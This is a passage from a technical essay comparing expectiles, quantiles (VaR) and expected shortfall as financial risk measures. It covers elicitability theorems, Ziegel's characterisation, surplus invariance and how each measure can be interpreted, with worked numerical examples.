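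Steinwart (2015) stresses in *Representation of Quasi-Monotone Functionals by Families of Separating Hyperplanes* that satisfying the condition is not enough to make a measure elicitable. The largest possible loss is a counterexample. It satisfies the condition because if two distributions both have a maximum of 10, so does every mixture of them. Now suppose it were elicitable, and consider a loss that is 10 with a tiny probability and 1 otherwise. A forecast of 10 would need a lower expected penalty than a forecast of 1, however tiny the probability. As that probability goes to zero, this implies that when the loss is 1, the penalty for forecasting 10 cannot exceed the penalty for forecasting 1. But when the loss is certain to be 1, a forecast of 1 must have a strictly lower penalty than any other forecast. Ziegel uses this contradiction to rule out the largest possible loss.

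The mode, the most likely value, is another counterexample. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* sets out a converse that holds under extra assumptions. Nicolas Lambert proved that a single-number measure with convex level sets is elicitable if it is continuous and not constant on any open set of distributions. Steinwart and co-authors extended this in 2014 to general probability spaces, for distributions with bounded densities. The theorems about coherent measures mainly use Osband's condition to show when no score can exist, rather than Steinwart's result, which shows when one does.

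### The families of consistent scores

An elicitable measure usually has many scores. Gneiting gives the complete family for quantiles, which combines results by Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000), and proved the corresponding theorem for expectiles. For a forecast x and an outcome y, the consistent scores are

- for the α-quantile: (1{y ≤ x} − α) × [G(x) − G(y)], where G never decreases;
- for the τ-expectile: |1{y ≤ x} − τ| × [Ψ(y) − Ψ(x) − Ψ′(x)(y − x)], where Ψ is convex.

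Here 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the loss is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise. With G(x) = x, the first formula is the asymmetric absolute error. In the second, the square bracket is the vertical gap at the outcome y between the curve Ψ and its tangent at the forecast x. With Ψ(x) = x², the gap is (y − x)², which gives the asymmetric squared error. The first score is strictly consistent if G is strictly increasing, and the second if Ψ is strictly convex, as long as the relevant expectations are finite.

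There are no others, at least among smooth scores that are never negative and are zero for a perfect forecast. Suppose a loss has two possible values and x is its expectile. The expected slope of the score and the expected value of the identification function must both be zero at x. Both expectations use the same two probabilities, so the ratio of slope to identification function must be the same at both outcomes. This holds for every pair of outcomes on opposite sides of x, so the slope equals the identification function times a factor that depends only on the forecast. Integrating over the forecast gives the formula, with the factor as the second derivative of Ψ. Gneiting calls this method Osband's principle.

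A suitable choice of Ψ or G keeps the expected score finite for heavy-tailed losses. Gneiting takes Ψ(y) = y²/(1 + |y|), which grows only linearly for large losses. The expected score is then finite whenever the mean is, so expectiles are elicitable even for losses with infinite variance. For quantiles, a bounded G gives a finite expected score for any distribution.

The freedom also has a drawback, because two consistent scores can disagree about forecasts that are both wrong. The ten equally likely losses from 1 to 10 show this at level 0.9:

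| Forecast | Expected score with Ψ(x) = x² | Expected score with Ψ(x) = x³ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.17 | 44.40 |
| 7.97 (expectile) | 1.85 | 37.36 |
| 9 | 2.13 | 44.64 |

Both scores are lowest at the expectile, but a forecast of 9 does better than a forecast of 7 under the first score and worse under the second. Consistency guarantees only that no forecast has a lower average score than the true expectile.

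### Ziegel's theorem

To find all the coherent measures that satisfy Osband's condition, Ziegel starts from a theorem that Shigeo Kusuoka proved in 2001. It states that every law-invariant coherent risk measure has the form

ρ(L) = the maximum, over all m in some set M, of the average of ES across levels, weighted by m.

Each m is a probability distribution over levels from 0 to 1. ES at level 0 is the mean, and ES at level 1 is the largest possible loss. If M contains only one m, ρ is a spectral risk measure. Ordinary ES is the special case in which that m puts all its probability on a single level.

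If the outcomes are lined up from mildest to worst, each m amounts to a set of weights that never decrease towards the worst end, and the result is the weighted average loss. The proof below is Ziegel's, slightly shortened and with the signs reversed.

Let w(q) be the risk of a loss that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Translation invariance and positive homogeneity then determine the risk of every loss with two possible values. If the loss is b with probability q and a smaller amount a otherwise, its risk is a + w(q)(b − a), so w(q) acts as a kind of inflated probability. In Kusuoka's representation, w(q) is the largest total weight that any m in M puts on the worst share q of outcomes. Let m_q be the m that reaches this maximum.

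Now consider a position that loses b with probability q and gains c otherwise, with b and c chosen so that its risk is zero. This requires w(q) × b = (1 − w(q)) × c. A position that never gains or loses anything also has zero risk, so by Osband's condition every mixture of the two has zero risk. Suppose the mixture uses the first position with probability v. The loss b then makes up the worst share vq of outcomes, and the gain c the mildest share v(1 − q). Since the maximum over M is zero, no m can give a positive result. For every m in M, therefore,

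(weight on the worst share vq) / (weight on the mildest share v(1 − q)) ≤ w(q) / (1 − w(q)).

This inequality rules out any m that puts no weight on the mildest outcomes, because the weight on the worst outcomes would then also have to be zero. It therefore rules out ES, which puts no weight on outcomes outside the tail.

Next, we apply the inequality to m_q, which puts weight w(q) on the worst share q and 1 − w(q) on the rest. Because the weights never decrease towards the worst end, the worst share vq gets at least v × w(q), and the mildest share v(1 − q) gets at most v × (1 − w(q)). The ratio on the left is therefore at least as large as the right side. By the inequality it can't be larger, so the two are equal, which is possible only if the weights are constant within each part. So m_q has two levels of weight, with a single jump between them.

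Finally, let v shrink towards zero. The inequality then says that for every m in M, the largest weight divided by the smallest is at most

R(q) = [w(q) / (1 − w(q))] / [q / (1 − q)].

For m_q this ratio is exactly R(q). Since the bound from any other probability p also applies to m_q, R(q) ≤ R(p). Swapping p and q gives the opposite inequality, so R is the same for all probabilities. In other words, the measure multiplies the odds of the bad outcome by a constant:

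w(q) = Rq / (Rq + 1 − q).

An expectile does the same with R = τ/(1 − τ), the ratio of 19 found earlier at level 0.95. ES at the same level has no constant multiplier, as this table shows for a bond that loses 100 in default:

| Default probability | 0.95-expectile | Multiplier of the odds | ES at 0.95 | Multiplier of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.1 | 19 | 20 | 24.8 |
| 2% | 27.9 | 19 | 40 | 32.7 |
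| 4% | 44.2 | 19 | 80 | 96 |
| 5% | 50.0 | 19 | 100 | infinite |

We use the weights again to extend the result from two-point losses to all losses. For every m in M, the largest weight is at most R times the smallest, and M contains the weights with a single jump by the factor R at any chosen point. The dual form in the previous section limits the weights for an expectile in the same way, and weights with a single jump attain its maximum. Therefore ρ is the expectile at level τ = R/(1 + R). This level is at least 1/2 because the weights never decrease towards the worst end, so R is at least 1.

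Ziegel's corollary that the mean is the only elicitable spectral risk measure follows. If M contains only one m, that m must equal m_q for every q. Its jump would then have to be everywhere, which is impossible, so there is no jump, R is 1, and the measure is the mean. Ziegel also shows that taking the worst of finitely many spectral measures yields no other elicitable measure. The proof assumes that w(q) is below 1 for some q. This excludes only the largest possible loss, which the argument above has already ruled out.

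### Other proofs and their assumptions

Weber's theorem starts from much less than coherence. It covers measures that are monotone and translation invariant, and assumes that mixing two acceptable distributions gives an acceptable one and mixing two unacceptable ones an unacceptable one. Apart from a continuity condition, Weber also assumes that some fixed gain can make up for a loss of any size, provided the loss is improbable enough. The measures that remain are the shortfall risk measures:

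ρ(L) = the smallest capital m for which E[ℓ(L − m)] ≤ 0,

where ℓ is a function that never decreases. Weber found that ℓ with one slope for shortages and a gentler slope for surpluses gives a coherent measure. As Ziegel remarks, he did not make the connection with the expectiles that statisticians had been using since 1987. Ziegel's own proof does without his regularity conditions, but covers only coherent measures.

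Delbaen and colleagues also do without those conditions. They assume that the measure is convex, which is a weaker requirement than coherence, and that losses are bounded. Without the conditions, ℓ may be infinite for large shortages. One of their examples requires capital equal to the mean loss or to the largest possible loss minus 1, whichever is greater, so that no shortage can exceed 1. Weber's compensation condition excludes this example because no gain can make up for a shortage above 1.

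Bellini and Bignozzi (2015), in *On elicitable risk measures*, place their technical assumptions on the score instead of the measure. They require the score to be accuracy rewarding, meaning that the expected penalty rises as a forecast moves away from the true value in either direction. They present their theorem as the answer to a question posed by Ziegel. All four approaches lead to expectiles in the coherent case, so the conclusion does not depend on any one set of technical conditions.

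### What "only" depends on

*The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022) concludes that anyone who needs elicitability and wants coherence must use an expectile. The theorem supports this under several conditions, some of which are easier to give up than others.

Law-invariance is hard to avoid if a measure is to be elicited. The expected loss under one fixed set of alternative probabilities is coherent, but it can assign different values to two positions with the same real distribution. If a score depends only on the forecast and the loss, its expected value for any forecast is the same for both positions, so it can't have a different unique minimum for each.

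The result also depends on which loss distributions are allowed. Ziegel's proof uses losses with two possible values and mixtures of them, and she expected that a more technical version would work for continuous losses. If a supervisor knew that all losses were normally distributed, ES would be elicitable. ES at level 0.975 would then equal the quantile at about 0.9903, so the score for that quantile would also work for ES. Few people would want to rely on this, since a common reason for using ES is that losses are not normal.

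The theorem does not determine how cautious the measure should be. The family includes the mean, which is the expectile at level 1/2, although it provides no buffer beyond the expected loss. Expectiles at levels below 1/2 are also elicitable, but they penalise diversification.

The result also applies only to forecasts that consist of a single number. More can be elicited when a forecaster reports two numbers. Forecasts of the mean and the mean square together give the variance, and Fissler and Ziegel proved that VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair.

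Quantiles qualify again if subadditivity is not required. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) considers measures that weight outcomes by rank in one fixed way, whether or not the weights increase towards the worst end. All of these are additive for comonotonic losses. Only four kinds satisfy Osband's condition, and they involve only quantiles, the smallest and largest possible losses, and the mean. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) gives a similar classification. Of the elicitable measures in this group, only the mean is coherent, so no measure that exceeds the expected loss is coherent, elicitable and additive for comonotonic losses. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (2024) lists further classifications, including one for measures that need not be monotone and one for measures that depend only on the tail.

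Positive homogeneity is the condition that excludes the most alternatives. Without it, every shortfall risk measure with a convex, strictly increasing ℓ is both convex and elicitable. The function ℓ(L − x) identifies the right capital x, and integrating it gives a score. With ℓ(u) = e^(γu) − 1, for example, the result is the entropic risk measure,

ρ(L) = (1/γ) × ln E[e^(γL)],

and a suitable score is (e^(γ(y − x)) − 1)/γ − (y − x). The parameter γ sets how steeply the penalty for a shortage grows.

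Requiring homogeneity again removes this freedom. The argument that singled out expectiles among the M-quantiles also applies to ℓ, so ℓ must consist of two straight lines meeting at zero, which gives the expectile.

The two kinds of measure give very different results for large positions. With γ = 0.02, a bond that loses 100 with probability 4% has an entropic risk of 11.4. Two units of the same bond have a risk of 57.3, about five times as much, while one unit each of two independent bonds has a risk of 22.8. The entropic measure is therefore lower for the diversified pair than for the concentrated holding. But it is not subadditive, since a bank with two units of one bond could cut its total requirement from 57.3 to 22.8 by splitting into two companies with one unit each.

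## Whether expectiles describe the size of losses and quantiles their frequency

A third argument for expectiles, less mathematical than those from coherence and elicitability, is that a quantile depends only on how often losses are large, while an expectile also depends on how large they are. Largely for this reason, Kuan, Yeh and Hsu proposed the expectile as a risk measure in *Assessing value at risk with CARE, the Conditional Autoregressive Expectile models* (2009).

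They compared two positions, each of which gains between 0 and 2 with probability 90%. Position A loses between 0 and 2 with probability 10%, with all amounts equally likely. Position B loses between 0 and 1 with probability 5% and between 1 and 3 with probability 5%. Although B can lose more, they have the same VaR, 0 at level 0.90 and 1 at level 0.95. Raising B's largest possible loss from 3 to 11, with the last 5% spread evenly between 1 and 11, would not change either figure. The 0.95-expectile is 0.38 for A and 0.58 for B, and B's rises to 2.60 if it can lose 11.

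Later papers repeated the claim. Daouia, Girard and Stupfler, in *Estimation of Tail Risk based on Extreme Expectiles*, credit it to Kuan and colleagues and write that expectiles depend on both the values in the tail and their probability, while quantiles depend only on how frequent those values are. *Joint inference on extreme expectiles for multivariate heavy-tailed distributions* (2020) criticises quantiles on the same ground, and Fernandes, Henriques and Mendes (2026), in *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles*, also say that expectiles reflect both probability and severity. The wording is sometimes looser, as when Daouia and Stupfler introduce the alternatives to quantiles as measures that "instead take their severity into account". A reader could conclude from this that quantiles measure frequency and expectiles measure size, but both conclusions are wrong.

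The balance condition gives an exact version. Splitting the expected surplus and the expected shortage each into a probability and an average gives

τ/(1 − τ) = [P(L ≤ e) / P(L > e)] × [average surplus / average shortage].

The first factor contains only frequencies and the second only sizes. For a continuous loss, the quantile satisfies the same equation without the second factor:

α/(1 − α) = P(L ≤ q) / P(L > q).

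A quantile therefore changes only if probability moves from one side of it to the other. It is still an amount of money, since the user chooses the frequency and the quantile is the corresponding size of loss.

An expectile combines the frequency and size of losses in one figure, and nobody can separate them from that figure alone. A bond that loses 100 with probability 4% and a bond that loses about 274 with probability 1% both have a 0.95-expectile of 44.2. In the equation, the first bond has a frequency factor of 24 and a size factor of 0.79, and the second has 99 and 0.19, so both products are 19. A board that saw only the 44.2 could not tell whether it faced a fairly common moderate loss or a rare severe one. The board could distinguish them using VaR at two levels. At 0.97, VaR is 100 for the first bond and 0 for the second, and at 0.995 it is 100 and 274.

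### Larger losses at the same frequency

Take the ten equally likely losses from 1 to 10 again, and raise the largest from 10 to 100. Nine of the ten losses are still at or below 9, so VaR at level 0.9 stays at 9. For the expectile, suppose that only the loss of 100 lies above it. The other nine losses sum to 45, and the balance condition is

0.9 × (100 − e) = 0.1 × (9e − 45),

which gives e = 52.5, up from 7.97. ES rises from 10 to 100.

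The advocates of expectiles are right about this case. A supervisor who watched only the VaR would not notice that the position's worst loss had become ten times as large. But 52.5 is an odd amount of capital for this position, because it is more than five times what the firm needs in nine cases out of ten and little more than half of what it needs in the tenth. The expectile here is a weighted average that gives the loss of 100 the same weight as the other nine losses together, so each further unit on the largest loss adds half a unit of capital.

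Kuan and colleagues ran a similar test by simulation. Most of their losses came from one normal distribution, but 1% were catastrophic losses from a second, more dispersed one, whose centre they moved from 1 out to 50. For each centre, they drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 losses. The 0.95-quantile stayed the same, because moving the catastrophic losses further out does not change it once they lie beyond it. The 0.95-expectile and the average loss beyond the quantile both rose steadily. At level 0.99, the quantile moved too, because the catastrophic losses then filled the whole tail, but it remained below the expectile.

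A change in the worst loss also moves low expectiles, which nobody would use to describe the worst losses. In the ten-loss example, changing the worst loss from 10 to 100 raises the 0.1-expectile from 3.03 to 5.3, while the 0.1-quantile stays at 1. *Expectile-based hydrological modelling for uncertainty estimation* (2022) similarly reports that altering the tail of a distribution raised every expectile but left the lower quantiles unchanged. So, unlike a quantile, an expectile at a given level does not describe one region of the distribution.

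### More frequent losses of the same size

If quantiles measured the frequency of losses, they should reflect a change in frequency alone. The table gives the three measures at level 0.95 for a bond that loses 100 if it defaults and nothing otherwise.

| Default probability | VaR | Expectile | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 37.0 | 60 |
| 4% | 0 | 44.2 | 80 |
| 6% | 100 | 54.8 | 100 |
| 8% | 100 | 62.3 | 100 |
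| 12% | 100 | 72.2 | 100 |

When the default probability rises from 4% to 6%, VaR jumps from 0 to 100, while the expectile moves from 44.2 to 54.8. Of the three measures, only the expectile is different for each of the five bonds. VaR is 0 for any bond with a default probability below 5% and 100 for any bond above it. ES rises in proportion to the default probability up to 5% and then stays constant, because the worst 5% of cases are already all defaults.

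In this example, the expectile therefore reflects the frequency of losses best of the three measures, although its advocates recommend it for reflecting their size. The example is extreme because the loss has only two possible values. With a continuous loss, VaR rises gradually as large losses become more frequent. But VaR can still jump, by smaller amounts, whenever a few large exposures dominate a portfolio.

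### The same information at different levels

These differences concern a single quantile or expectile, taken at one level. The quantiles at all levels together determine the whole distribution, and so do the expectiles. Both families therefore contain the same information about sizes and frequencies.

Jones (1994), in *Expectiles and M-quantiles are quantiles*, proved that the expectiles of a loss are the ordinary quantiles of another distribution, which an explicit formula relates to the first. If G is the distribution function of this second distribution, then

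G(x) = E[(x − L)⁺] / E|L − x|,

the share of the expected distance from x that lies below x. The τ-expectile is the point at which this share reaches τ.

The simplest example is a coin toss, where the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For x between 0 and 1, the expected distance below x is x/2 and the total expected distance is 1/2, so G(x) = x. G is therefore the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and the τ-expectile of the coin toss is τ, a result Daouia and colleagues list in their cookbook. The quantiles of the coin toss take only the values 0 and 1. G has no jumps even though the distribution of the loss does, which is why the expectile of the bond moved smoothly as the default probability rose.

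One can also work backwards from the expectiles to the original distribution. Write m for the mean, which is the expectile at level 1/2. The definition of G gives the expected excess above any x other than the mean as

E[(L − x)⁺] = (1 − G(x)) × (x − m) / (2G(x) − 1).

The slope of this curve is minus the probability of a loss above x. For the coin toss, G(x) = x and m = 1/2, so the expected excess is (1 − x)/2. Its slope is −1/2, and the probability of a loss above x is 1/2. Statisticians use this connection to obtain quantiles from a set of fitted expectiles, as *A short note on quantile and expectile estimation in unequal probability samples* describes.

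A single quantile also has an expectile equal to it, at some other level. Qiwei Yao and Howell Tong gave the mapping in 1996: the α-quantile q is the expectile at level τ = G(q). If the loss is continuous with mean zero, VaR and ES at level α are enough to find this level, a result that Fernandes and colleagues credit to a 2018 paper by James Ming Chen. With losses counted as positive, the formula is

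1 − τ = (1 − α)(ES − VaR) / [VaR + 2(1 − α)(ES − VaR)].

The gap between ES and VaR is the average shortage for a firm that holds the VaR as capital. The wider the gap, the lower the expectile level that corresponds to a given VaR.

The mapping therefore depends on the distribution, and most of all on its tail. The next table gives, for each expectile, the level of the quantile with the same value.

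| Distribution of the loss | Quantile level matching the 0.95-expectile | Quantile level matching the 0.99-expectile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.813 | 0.909 |
| Normal | 0.873 | 0.957 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.922 | 0.982 |
| Pareto, ξ = 2/3 | 0.979 | 0.995 |

A firm that holds the 0.99-expectile would run short about 9% of the time if its losses were uniform, but only about 0.5% of the time if they had the Pareto distribution in the last row. Kuan and colleagues found the same tendency in simulations of uniform, normal and Student t distributions. They consider this an advantage and call the expectile a flexible VaR whose tail probability adjusts to the data. A regulator who fixes VaR at 0.99 tolerates a shortage on 1% of days, however severe the shortages are. Fixing the expectile level instead allows fewer shortages when they are likely to be severe, but the regulator can't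 tell how many without knowing the distribution.

In 1993 Roger Koenker published a distribution for which no adjustment is needed, because its expectile and quantile coincide at every level. RDocumentation's *pkoenker*, a manual page for software that computes expectiles, gives a formula that simplifies to

F(x) = ½ × [1 + x/√(4 + x²)].

Integrating the probability of a loss above x gives an expected excess of ½ × [√(4 + x²) − x]. Because the mean is zero, the expected distance below x is larger by exactly x, which makes it ½ × [√(4 + x²) + x]. The two add up to √(4 + x²), so the share of this total below x is ½ × [1 + x/√(4 + x²)], which equals F(x). At level 0.99, the expectile and the quantile are both 9.85.

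The two measures coincide here because the average surplus equals the average shortage at every point of this distribution, so the size factor in the equation is 1 and only the frequencies remain. *Relating Quantiles and Expectiles under Weighted-Symmetry* (Abdous and Remillard, 1995) describes distributions for which the two measures coincide at one particular level. Suppose a loss falls short of 10 by some random amount with probability 90%, and otherwise exceeds 10 by a random amount with the same distribution. Then 10 is both the 0.9-quantile and the 0.9-expectile. More generally, for a continuous loss the two measures agree at a given level exactly when the average surplus and the average shortage are equal.

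### Which is larger in a heavy tail

Koenker's distribution is a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, scaled by √2. Its tail index ξ is 1/2, so its variance is infinite. For heavy-tailed losses, high expectiles lie below the quantiles at the same levels when ξ is less than 1/2 and above them when ξ is greater.

To see why, let τ be very close to 1 and the tail Pareto-like with ξ below 1. The expectile e is then so large that nearly all outcomes are tiny in comparison, and the average surplus is about e. In a Pareto tail the average shortage beyond e is about e × ξ/(1 − ξ). The size factor is therefore about (1 − ξ)/ξ, or 1/ξ − 1, and the equation gives

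P(L > e) ≈ (1/ξ − 1) × (1 − τ).

The quantile q at the same level has P(L > q) = 1 − τ. Since the tail probability falls like x to the power −1/ξ, it follows that

e/q ≈ (1/ξ − 1)^(−ξ).

Daouia, Girard and Stupfler credit the result on tail probabilities to Bellini and colleagues. They also derive correction terms for levels that are high but not extreme.

| Tail index ξ | Chance of exceeding the expectile, as a multiple of 1 − τ | Expectile divided by quantile |
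|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0.79 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 1.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 7.2 |

The limiting ratio of the expectile to the quantile grows without bound as ξ approaches 1. For ξ below 1/2, it is at least about 0.76. Share returns have a ξ of roughly 1/3, so using a high expectile instead of the quantile at the same level lowers the capital figure by about a fifth.

Fernandes and colleagues state that at equal levels above 1/2 an expectile is always below both VaR and ES, however thick the tail. They are right about ES. In dual form, each of the two measures is the largest mean loss over a set of reweightings of the outcomes, and the set for ES includes every reweighting in the expectile's. They are wrong about VaR, since a Pareto loss of at least 1 with ξ = 2/3 has a 0.99-quantile of 21.5 and a 0.99-expectile of 35.8. In samples of real losses the expectile can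 still be lower than the quantile, as Daouia and Stupfler found even for storm and tornado losses with an estimated ξ above 1/2.

When losses have light tails, high expectiles remain well inside the distribution. For a loss spread evenly between −1 and 1, the 0.99-quantile is 0.98 and the 0.99-expectile is only 0.82. *Extreme expectile estimation for short-tailed data* (2022) points out that extreme expectiles of such data are much closer to the centre than the corresponding quantiles. Anyone who chose expectiles to give more weight to extreme losses would therefore get a measure that gives them less weight here than VaR at the same level.

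### Whether larger gains should reduce the capital

An expectile responds to the size of every outcome, including gains. Return to the losses from 1 to 10 and replace the smallest, the loss of 1, by a gain of 99. The other nine outcomes stay as they were. The losses from 6 to 10 sum to 40, and the remaining five outcomes sum to −85, so the balance condition is

0.9 × (40 − 5e) = 0.1 × (5e + 85).

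The 0.9-expectile falls from 7.97 to 5.5. VaR stays at 9 and ES at 10.

The firm's creditors are worse off under the new figure. Lowering capital from 7.97 to 5.5 raises the firm's chance of running short from 30% to 50% and its expected shortage from 0.31 to 1.25. If the gain were 486 instead of 99, the expectile would be zero, and the firm would need no capital even though it loses between 2 and 10 in nine cases out of ten.

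Kuan and colleagues interpret the expectile as a compromise between the cost of running short and the cost of holding more capital than turned out to be necessary. That interpretation works as long as the outcomes are losses. When the firm gains 99 while holding 5.5, the surplus in the balance condition is 104.5. At most 5.5 of this was idle capital. The rest is profit, and it is hard to see why profit should count as a cost of holding too much capital. The expectile can instead be read as a requirement on the ratio of expected gains to expected losses, which makes the dependence on gains deliberate.

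Whether that is desirable depends on who receives the gains. *Capital adequacy tests and limited liability of financial institutions* (Koch-Medina, Moreno-Bromberg and Munari, 2014) considers a company whose owners have limited liability. The owners keep any excess of assets over debts but do not have to cover a shortfall, so the creditors bear it. Two companies that would default in the same circumstances by the same amounts are therefore equally dangerous to creditors, however much either earns in good times, and a regulator who acts for creditors should pass both or fail both. The paper calls a test with this property surplus-invariant.

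Gao and Munari (2017), in *Surplus-invariant risk measures*, extend the argument to clearing houses, which collect margin from traders and bear only their losses. They say it does not apply to an investor who trades risk against return, or to a firm that prices a contract, because each receives the gains as well as the losses and so has reason to count both. An expectile suits these purposes better than it suits a supervisor. A bank may retain this year's profit to absorb next year's loss, which could give a supervisor a reason to count gains too. But the bank may also pay the profit out as dividends, and it needs the capital before anyone knows whether it will make a profit or a loss.

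VaR gives a surplus-invariant test. A position passes if its VaR is zero or less, which depends only on the probability of a loss and not on the size of the gains. ES does not give such a test, although it was unaffected by the gain of 99 above. Suppose a position loses 100 with probability 4% and otherwise gains a fixed amount. The worst 5% of cases then includes some gains, which offset part of the loss. If the gain is zero, ES at level 0.95 is 80. If the gain is 400, ES is zero and the position passes without any capital. The 0.95-expectile is already zero at a gain of about 79.

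Koch-Medina and colleagues proved, under a mild continuity condition, that only one law-invariant, coherent test is surplus-invariant, and it rejects every position that has any chance of a loss. To see why, suppose a surplus-invariant test accepts a position that loses 100 with probability 4% and gains something otherwise. It must also accept the position with the gain removed. Because the test is law-invariant, it also accepts each of twenty-five positions with that same distribution, arranged so that exactly one loses 100 in every outcome. Because it is subadditive, it then accepts all twenty-five together, which is a certain loss of 100.

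According to Gao and Munari, a 1996 technical report by Artzner and co-authors, the founders of the theory, listed a form of surplus invariance among the defining properties of a coherent measure, requiring that the risk number itself never depend on gains. This is incompatible with translation invariance, which requires a sure gain to lower the number. The version published in 1999 contained translation invariance instead.

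*Loss-Based Risk Measures* (Cont, Deguest and He, 2011) instead proposes measures that depend only on losses. An expectile can be made to do the same by counting every gain as zero. In the example with the gain of 99, this gives 7.94, close to the original 7.97. But after the firm raises 7.94, three outcomes still leave it short, and the expectile of those shortages, with every surplus counted as zero, is 1.09. The rule would therefore require more capital, and would keep doing so until no loss could exceed the total. Koch-Medina and colleagues object that under nearly all the example measures in the 2011 paper, only a firm that cannot default needs no further capital.

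Since coherent measures must count some gains, what matters in choosing between expectiles and ES is how many they count. ES counts only gains that fall within the worst (1 − α) share of cases, and for most trading portfolios at high levels there are none. An expectile counts all of them. If larger gains lower the mean loss by a small amount and nothing above the expectile changes, the mean-plus-loading formula from the start implies that the expectile falls by that amount divided by

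1 + (2τ − 1)/(1 − τ) × P(L > e).

For a normal loss at level 0.99, the divisor is about 5.2, so each extra unit of expected gain reduces the capital by 0.19. For a Pareto-like tail, the reduction tends to ξ as τ approaches 1, by the limit for P(L > e) given above. With ξ = 1/3, each extra unit of expected gain reduces the capital by a third of a unit however strict the level, but this reduction becomes small relative to the total capital, which grows with the level.

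The divisor is never below 1 at levels of 1/2 and above, which limits abuse. A firm cannot reduce its expectile by buying a lottery ticket that pays off in good times, unless the ticket costs less than its expected payoff. In the ten-loss example, a claim that pays 100 when the original loss is 1 has an expected payoff of 10. If the firm pays 10 for it, every loss rises by 10 before any payoff, and the expectile goes from 7.97 to 15.5. The distortion arises when businesses differ in profitability. Two lenders with identical losses in bad years would hold the same VaR capital, but under an expectile the one that earns more in good years would hold less.

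## The case for quantiles: a number with a plain meaning

If a bank has a one-day 99% VaR of 10 million, it should expect to lose more than 10 million on about one day in a hundred, which is two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. A director with no training in statistics can understand that and decide whether it is too often. This interpretation holds for every portfolio, however its losses are distributed. An expectile at level 0.99 can't be interpreted this way, because the chance of exceeding it depends on the distribution.

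VaR keeps its plain meaning even for losses that have no mean. For the Student t distribution with one degree of freedom, the 99% VaR is about 31.8, but no expectile exists. A bank could still compute an expectile from a sample of such losses, since every sample has an average, but the estimate would not converge as the sample grew.

A less obvious advantage of quantiles is that they are easy to convert when the loss is transformed. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, uses the rule that for any increasing function h, the quantile of h(L) is h applied to the quantile of L. Many market models forecast logarithmic returns, while the bank needs a figure in money. If the 99% VaR of the logarithmic loss on a position of 100 million is 0.05, the VaR in money is 100 million × (1 − e^(−0.05)), or about 4.88 million. The bank can calculate this without going back to the full distribution.

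Insurance gives another example. Take the ten equally likely losses from 1 to 10 and suppose that an insurer pays only the part of each loss above 5. The VaR of the loss at level 0.9 is 9, so the VaR of the insurer's payment is 9 − 5 = 4. The 0.9-expectile of the loss is 7.97, and subtracting 5 would give 2.97. But the payments are 0 in five cases and otherwise 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the balance condition for them is

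0.9 × (9 − 2e) = 0.1 × (8e − 6),

which gives about 3.35. Expectiles carry over only when the transformation consists of adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. ES has the same limitation.

Koenker calls quantiles "inherently local". A quantile changes only if probability moves from one side of it to the other, which makes it resistant to outliers. A reader who knows the 99% VaR therefore knows one point of the distribution exactly, and nothing about the 99% of days with smaller losses can change what the figure means.

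### What the critics of expectiles object to

When Newey and Powell introduced expectiles in 1987, they conceded that expectiles may be harder to interpret than quantiles. In 2013 the journal *Statistical Modelling* published Thomas Kneib's article *Beyond mean regression* with several replies. Koenker's reply, *Living beyond our means*, was the harshest. He dismissed expectiles as opaque and unhelpful and consigned them to "the spittoon".

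Other critics are milder. Emmer and colleagues find expectiles conceptually less intuitive than VaR and ES, but advise keeping expectiles in mind for specific applications. Daouia and Stupfler say expectiles have "a less natural interpretation" but still regard them as reasonable alternatives to VaR and ES.

In *Expectile and quantile regression*, Schulze Waltrup, Sobotka and colleagues (2015) compared the popularity of the two methods by counting citations. In November 2013 they found about 1,850 for the 1978 paper by Koenker and Bassett that introduced quantile regression, and about 100 for Powell and Newey's paper on expectiles. They blamed the gap on the lack of an intuitive interpretation for expectiles. *A short note on quantile and expectile estimation in unequal probability samples* gives the same explanation, citing Kneib.

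The difference in the two papers' ages explains little of the gap in citations. Koenker and Bassett's paper had collected about 53 citations a year and Powell and Newey's just under four, a ratio of about fourteen to one. But citation counts don't show why people preferred one method. Besides having a plain meaning, quantile regression resists outliers, and Powell and Newey had presented expectiles mainly as a way to test the assumptions of a regression. In 2013 the theorem that makes expectiles attractive in finance had only just begun to appear. The count therefore measures how popular the two ideas were in regression, before most of the case for expectiles as risk measures existed. Schulze Waltrup and colleagues themselves concluded that expectiles deserve a niche.

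### Odds in money instead of odds in days

Fabio Bellini and Elena Di Bernardino gave the most developed reply in *Risk management with expectiles* (2017). As Fernandes and colleagues summarise it, the expectile is the amount of capital one must add to a position to make its expected gain–loss ratio sufficiently high.

This is the balance condition again, with surpluses called gains and shortages called losses. For a continuous loss distribution at level 0.99, VaR is the amount at which days with gains are 99 times as likely as days with losses, while the expectile is the amount at which the expected gain is 99 times the expected loss.

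Investors already use the omega ratio, which Con Keating and William Shadwick introduced in 2002. It is the expected amount by which a return exceeds a chosen threshold, divided by the expected amount by which it falls short. For a fund with normally distributed annual returns, a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 15%, the omega ratio at a threshold of zero is about 2.3. An expectile is the threshold at which the omega ratio equals τ/(1 − τ). Bellini, Bernhard Klar and Alfred Müller showed that ranking two positions by their expectiles at all levels is the same as ranking them by their omega ratios at all thresholds.

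So an expectile has an exact meaning that does not depend on the distribution. It is less clear whether that meaning is helpful for capital, partly because of the word "gain". A firm that holds 7.97 and loses 5 has a gain of 2.97 in this reading, although it is 5 poorer. The word fits better for judging whether a trade is acceptable with no capital added. The expectile is then zero or less exactly when the trade's expected gains are at least τ/(1 − τ) times its expected losses, where both terms have their ordinary sense.

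The gain–loss ratio is also hard to observe. A director can check VaR by counting the days on which the loss exceeded it. Checking the ratio requires dividing the sum of a year's surpluses by the sum of its shortages, and with a strict level the shortages come from two or three days. If losses exceed the capital on 1% of days, independently of one another, about one year in twelve has no shortage and the observed ratio is infinite.

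### Which level to choose

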